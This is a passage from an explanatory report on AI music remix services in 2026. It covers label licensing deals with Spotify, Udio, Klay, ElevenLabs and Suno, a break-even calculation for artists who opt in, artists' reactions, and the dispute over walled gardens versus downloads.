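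Universal artists who opt in would earn money both when Udio trains on their work and when users generate music based on it, according to Electronic Groove's *UMG and Udio resolve lawsuit, announce AI music platform for 2026*. The training payments would give an artist some income even if few fans chose her songs. The labels and Udio have not published the rates.

Klay was the first AI music company to get licences from Universal, Sony and Warner. Its users would be able to stream and remake songs, according to Particle News' *Warner settles with Udio as all three majors license AI startup Klay*. In September 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it was developing a platform with Universal for remixes, mashups and "personalized vocal experiences" with participating artists.

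| | Spotify | Udio | Klay | ElevenLabs | Suno |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Major labels signed** | Universal; Sony and Warner in talks in October 2026 | Universal, Warner | Universal, Sony, Warner | Universal | Warner |
| **Launch status** | Expected in early 2027 | Planned for 2026; still to come in September | Still to come in September 2026 | In development in September 2026 | Unreleased in early December 2026 |
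| **Price** | $4–5 a month on top of Premium, not final | Subscription, price not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| **Consent** | Each artist opts in | Each artist opts in | Opt-in | Participating artists only | Each artist opts in |
| **Payment** | Plays earn from the streaming pool; split of the add-on fee unsettled | For training and for what users generate; rates not public | Terms not public | A share of "the value created"; terms not public | Artists get paid; method not public |
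| **Can fans take remixes away?** | Anyone on Spotify can play them; no export announced | No | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The September dates for Udio and Klay come from Kyncl's note, which described their remix services as still to come.

The first row shows Suno's catalogue problem. An artist signed to Universal normally cannot offer Suno her recordings, even if she wants to, because Universal controls them and is suing Suno. Universal's artists include Ariana Grande, Kendrick Lamar and Elton John, according to WNYC's *Should fans be able to alter the music they love using AI?* For now, the major artists Suno can realistically hope to sign are mostly those whose rights Warner or BMG controls.

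### Why a major artist might join

The Rundown argues that paid remixes could give major artists a financial reason to work with a company they might otherwise avoid. The money would come from the artists' existing fans and songs.

Söderström has made the most detailed case for this income. He compares music with film and television, where studios make a lot of money from new versions of old stories. In Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify eyes AI derivatives as new revenue stream for artists*, he calls new takes on existing songs "an untapped opportunity". He says an artist from the 1980s or 1990s currently has to hope that another artist will cover or remix one of her songs, but that thousands of fans could do it with the new tool.

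The comparison is strongest for a singer who does not write her own material. When another singer records an ordinary cover, the songwriter gets royalties but the original performer usually gets nothing. Spotify says it would pay both the original artist and the songwriter for fans' versions.

Joining a licensed remix tool might also give artists some control. Fans already share altered versions of songs online, often without paying anyone, and they can keep doing so even if an artist refuses every licensed tool. If she joins one, she gets paid and may be able to limit what people do. Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, has promised that artists and songwriters will decide whether a service can use their voice, name, image, lyrics or composition, according to 송.

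Contact with fans is the vaguest of the promised benefits. Each remix on Spotify would link to the original, so someone who heard a dance version of a folk song could find the folk singer. She might gain listeners this way, but she would not learn who they are or be able to write to them. Still, a fan who spends an evening remixing one of her songs may grow more attached to her and later buy a concert ticket.

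The labels may also benefit more broadly. *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform* (Angelo, 2026) describes such agreements as a way to turn AI companies from targets of lawsuits into paying customers, and as a bet that fans will find the technology less mysterious once they have played with it. This gives a label a reason to want its artists to join even if the first payments are small. The artist has less to gain, since she is risking her own reputation.

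### A break-even calculation

An artist breaks even when a remix tool earns her as much as joining costs. The costs could include fewer plays of her originals, time spent deciding what fans may do, and lost work with sponsors who dislike AI. Suppose a star estimates the total at $500,000 a year.

artist's income = paying fans × yearly price × artist's share

A fan would pay $54 a year at $4.50 a month, the middle of the range Spotify is considering. If Spotify keeps a third, the remaining $36 goes to rights holders. The star would get $7.20 with a 20% royalty, or $18 with an equal split. The $500,000 cost and the 20% royalty are assumptions, and the example combines the money for recordings and compositions.

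fans needed with a 20% royalty = $500,000 ÷ $7.20 = about 69,000

fans needed with an equal split = $500,000 ÷ $18 = about 28,000

A star with tens of millions of listeners could plausibly find that many. However, that number is enough only if those fans remix nobody else's songs. The add-on gives fans access to every participating artist, and rights holders would presumably have to divide the fee among them. If the average fan remixed ten artists equally, the star would need about 690,000 fans with the 20% royalty or 280,000 with the equal split.

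In the main public forecast of demand, Ian Moore, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, estimated that 7% to 8% of Spotify's American subscribers might buy the add-on by the end of 2028. Spotify had 293 million subscribers worldwide in May 2026. If we also assume that 60 million of them were American, a 7.5% take-up would mean 4.5 million buyers.

The next table shows what the star would earn if her songs made up 1% of fans' remixing. For comparison, it applies Spotify's likely price and cut to Suno's 2 million paying subscribers, although Suno has not announced a separate charge.

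| Scenario | Paying fans | Rights holders' total per year | Star's income, 20% royalty | Star's income, equal split |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spotify, 7.5% of US subscribers | 4.5 million | $162 million | $324,000 | $810,000 |
| Suno, all current subscribers | 2 million | $72 million | $144,000 | $360,000 |
| Suno, 7.5% of subscribers | 150,000 | $5.4 million | $10,800 | $27,000 |

The star would break even on Spotify with the equal split but not with the 20% royalty, so the contract matters as much as the number of fans. She would fall short on Suno even if every current subscriber paid. Spotify could also pay her for plays by people without the add-on, while Suno has announced no payment for plays.

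Suno's figures could be better than this. Its subscribers already pay to make music, so they may be much more interested in remixing than the average Spotify listener. Suno is also growing fast, and an artist who joined early would have fewer competitors on the service. If she attracted 5% of the remixing and half of Suno's subscribers paid, she would earn $360,000 under the 20% royalty and $900,000 under the equal split. That might persuade a star to join, but many things would have to go right at once.

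There is little evidence of demand for paid remixes. Suno's revenue shows that people will pay to make songs, but almost all of it came from generating original music, so it is a poor measure of how many people want to change an existing hit. Creative Bloq's *The Spotify AI remixing controversy is about more than just music* describes the reaction to Spotify's plan as tepid among both users and musicians. Online comments are a poor guide to sales, though, because people who dislike AI music are more likely to post about it than people who might pay $5.

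### Why artists hesitate, and the replies

One objection to joining is that the payments would be small, and the calculation gives it some support. A label could respond by guaranteeing a star's income, for example by paying her $500,000 in advance and deducting that sum from her later remix income. The label or the service, rather than the star, would then bear the risk that too few fans paid. Suno could offer guarantees to a handful of stars to attract subscribers, but offering them to everyone would be too expensive.

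Other artists worry about what people might do with their identities. A singer may spend years deciding which songs suit her, then hear a fan's version in which she appears to sing something crude or bad. A service can let her withhold her voice or ban certain lyrics, but no one can anticipate everything a fan might find funny. Stricter limits would protect her better but make the tool less fun.

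A remix can also compete with its original, since a listener who prefers the remix has less reason to play the original. Spotify's plan addresses this well. It plans to pay the original's rights holders for plays of the remix and count those plays towards the original's chart position, so a popular remix might help a song climb the charts. Suno has not announced anything similar, and fans may spend time remixing on Suno that they would otherwise have spent streaming the artist on Spotify.

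Creative Bloq warns that, in the longer term, artists could feel they have to join. If songs that fans can remix get more attention and appear in more playlists, other songs may become harder to find. The way Spotify divides its pool makes this more plausible, because an artist who refuses would lose a little of her share whenever fans' remixes drew plays to someone else. The effect would be tiny if few people used the tool.

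One objection to joining Suno is that it would keep generating original songs that can compete with those of the artists it hopes to recruit. Spotify doesn't face this objection because its tool is for making versions of existing songs. A star who joined Suno would be lending her reputation to a service that helps produce the music she competes against.

The reply is that refusing to join would do little to stop this competition. Warner's promise of individual choice does not appear to cover training, so a Warner singer who stayed out of the remix tools would give up the income from them, while v6 could still generate songs using whatever it had learned from her recordings. This argument may persuade an artist who thinks only about money. But an artist who joined in this situation could reasonably feel that the choice was less free than Suno's talk of opting in suggests.

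### Artists who have accepted or refused

Current stars have been harder to sign up for Spotify's tool than some veteran acts, one person familiar with the plans told the Financial Times. That makes sense, since veterans may live mainly on old recordings and welcome anything that gets people playing them again. Current stars have more to lose because they earn more from new songs, tours and sponsorship, which all depend on their image.

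Olivia Rodrigo, who is signed to Universal, told The Hollywood Reporter in October 2026 that "I would never use AI in any of my music" and called this a "hard line". Music Business Worldwide notes that she was talking about her own music, not Spotify's tool. An artist could refuse to write with AI but still let fans rework her finished songs, though Rodrigo's tone does not suggest that she would be easy to persuade.

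Other artists besides Ali Gatie have been more willing. In 2023 Grimes invited people to make songs with an AI version of her voice in return for half the royalties. In a limited experiment later that year, nine artists, including Charli XCX, John Legend and T-Pain, let a small group of YouTube creators generate soundtracks of up to 30 seconds in their voices. The experiment shows that some famous singers will lend their voices under tight restrictions, but joining a permanent service open to millions of fans is a bigger commitment.

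Universal and Spotify have described artist recruitment differently. 송 reports that Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, told investors the company had discussed the product with thousands of artists and that a significant percentage had already agreed. Less than a month later, Luiga said Spotify thought its product was ready but needed more artists, because it would be poor if it launched with too few. He would not say how many had agreed and left that question to the labels.

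Both accounts may be true if most of the artists who agreed are not very famous. Luiga's is more informative, because a finance chief speaking to investors has little reason to exaggerate a problem with his own product. It also suggests that artists' consent is a more serious obstacle than the technology. Fans will not pay much for a service that lacks their favourite artists, who have little reason to join until fans are paying. If Spotify struggles with this despite having 293 million subscribers and Universal's help, Suno will probably find it harder.

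### The dispute over walled gardens

Universal Music Group wants fans' AI creations to stay inside the service that made them. When it settled with Udio, Universal announced that even songs from Udio's existing generator would remain "controlled within a walled garden" while Udio built its new service. Users of that service will not be able to download their creations or share them elsewhere, according to AI Musicpreneur, a trade blog.

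A walled garden, which keeps remixes inside the service, has practical advantages. The service can count every play of a remix and pay the right people. If an artist changes her mind, it can remove the remixes of her songs, which is nearly impossible once fans have saved the files. The remixes also cannot take royalties from human recordings on other streaming services.

Suno's Paul Sinclair took the opposite view when he called for "open studios". The word "studio" fits how many of Suno's customers use it. Gatie, for example, could not finish his demos with his producers if the audio had to stay on the service. A teacher who makes a song for a school play also needs to take the audio elsewhere. Suno has a commercial reason for this position too, because people will pay more for music they can use outside the service.

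Udio disabled downloads in October 2025, as soon as it had settled with Universal. Angry users complained and some cancelled their subscriptions, according to Particle News' *UMG settles with Udio, paves way for licensed AI music platform*. In early November, Udio gave users 48 hours to download songs they had already made.

That reaction is a better guide to what would happen if Suno ended downloads of original generations than to whether fans would accept closed remixes. Udio's customers had paid for one kind of service and suddenly got another, and many were worried about losing their own work. A fan who joined a closed remix service from the start would know the rules and would be remixing someone else's song. The number of cancellations is also not public.

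Universal's preferred model, which keeps remixes inside the service where they are made, suits Spotify better than Suno partly because Spotify has more users. Spotify had 761 million users in May 2026, so a remix that never leaves it can still find a huge audience, and many fans might hardly notice the restriction. Fans on a smaller service would have far fewer people to share a remix with, so the restriction would affect them more.

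A wall can't prevent all copying, because anyone can record a song as it plays through a speaker or a computer. Udio plans to fingerprint its songs so that other services can recognise and block copies, but the research company Water & Music points out that this works only if those services are willing to check. A wall would still stop most casual copying, which may be enough for the labels.

### Whether Suno could win over Universal or Sony

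Udio won Universal's agreement by promising to replace its original generator with a closed remix service. Suno wants to offer remixes alongside its generator, and Complete Music Update presumes this is why Universal is still suing.

Confining only the remixes to Suno's platform would protect participating artists' recordings without taking away what most of Suno's customers pay for. Warner's agreement is evidence that a major label can accept limited downloads from Suno.

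Keeping the remixes on Suno would probably not be enough for Universal, because it would not reduce the number of other Suno songs on streaming services, which is part of Universal's complaint in court. Universal also needs Suno less than it did a year ago, since it can now offer its artists remix services from Spotify, Udio, Klay and ElevenLabs. To get Universal's agreement, Suno would probably have to restrict downloads much further and also pay for its earlier training.

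Suno has good reason to resist ending downloads completely. Its valuation was $2.45 billion in November 2025 and had more than doubled by September 2026, while paying subscribers could still download their songs. Without downloads, it could lose many subscribers to generators that allow them, which would leave less revenue to share with any label, including Universal.

Sony may be easier to persuade. It has licensed Klay and was negotiating with Spotify in October, so it does not object to fan remixes in principle, and it has been less associated than Universal with the demand for walled gardens. But it is pursuing the same claims against Suno in court and has no obvious reason to settle cheaply while those claims are strong. A fair use ruling in Suno's favor would make it harder for both labels to insist on a walled garden, while a loss might force Suno to accept one to stay in business.
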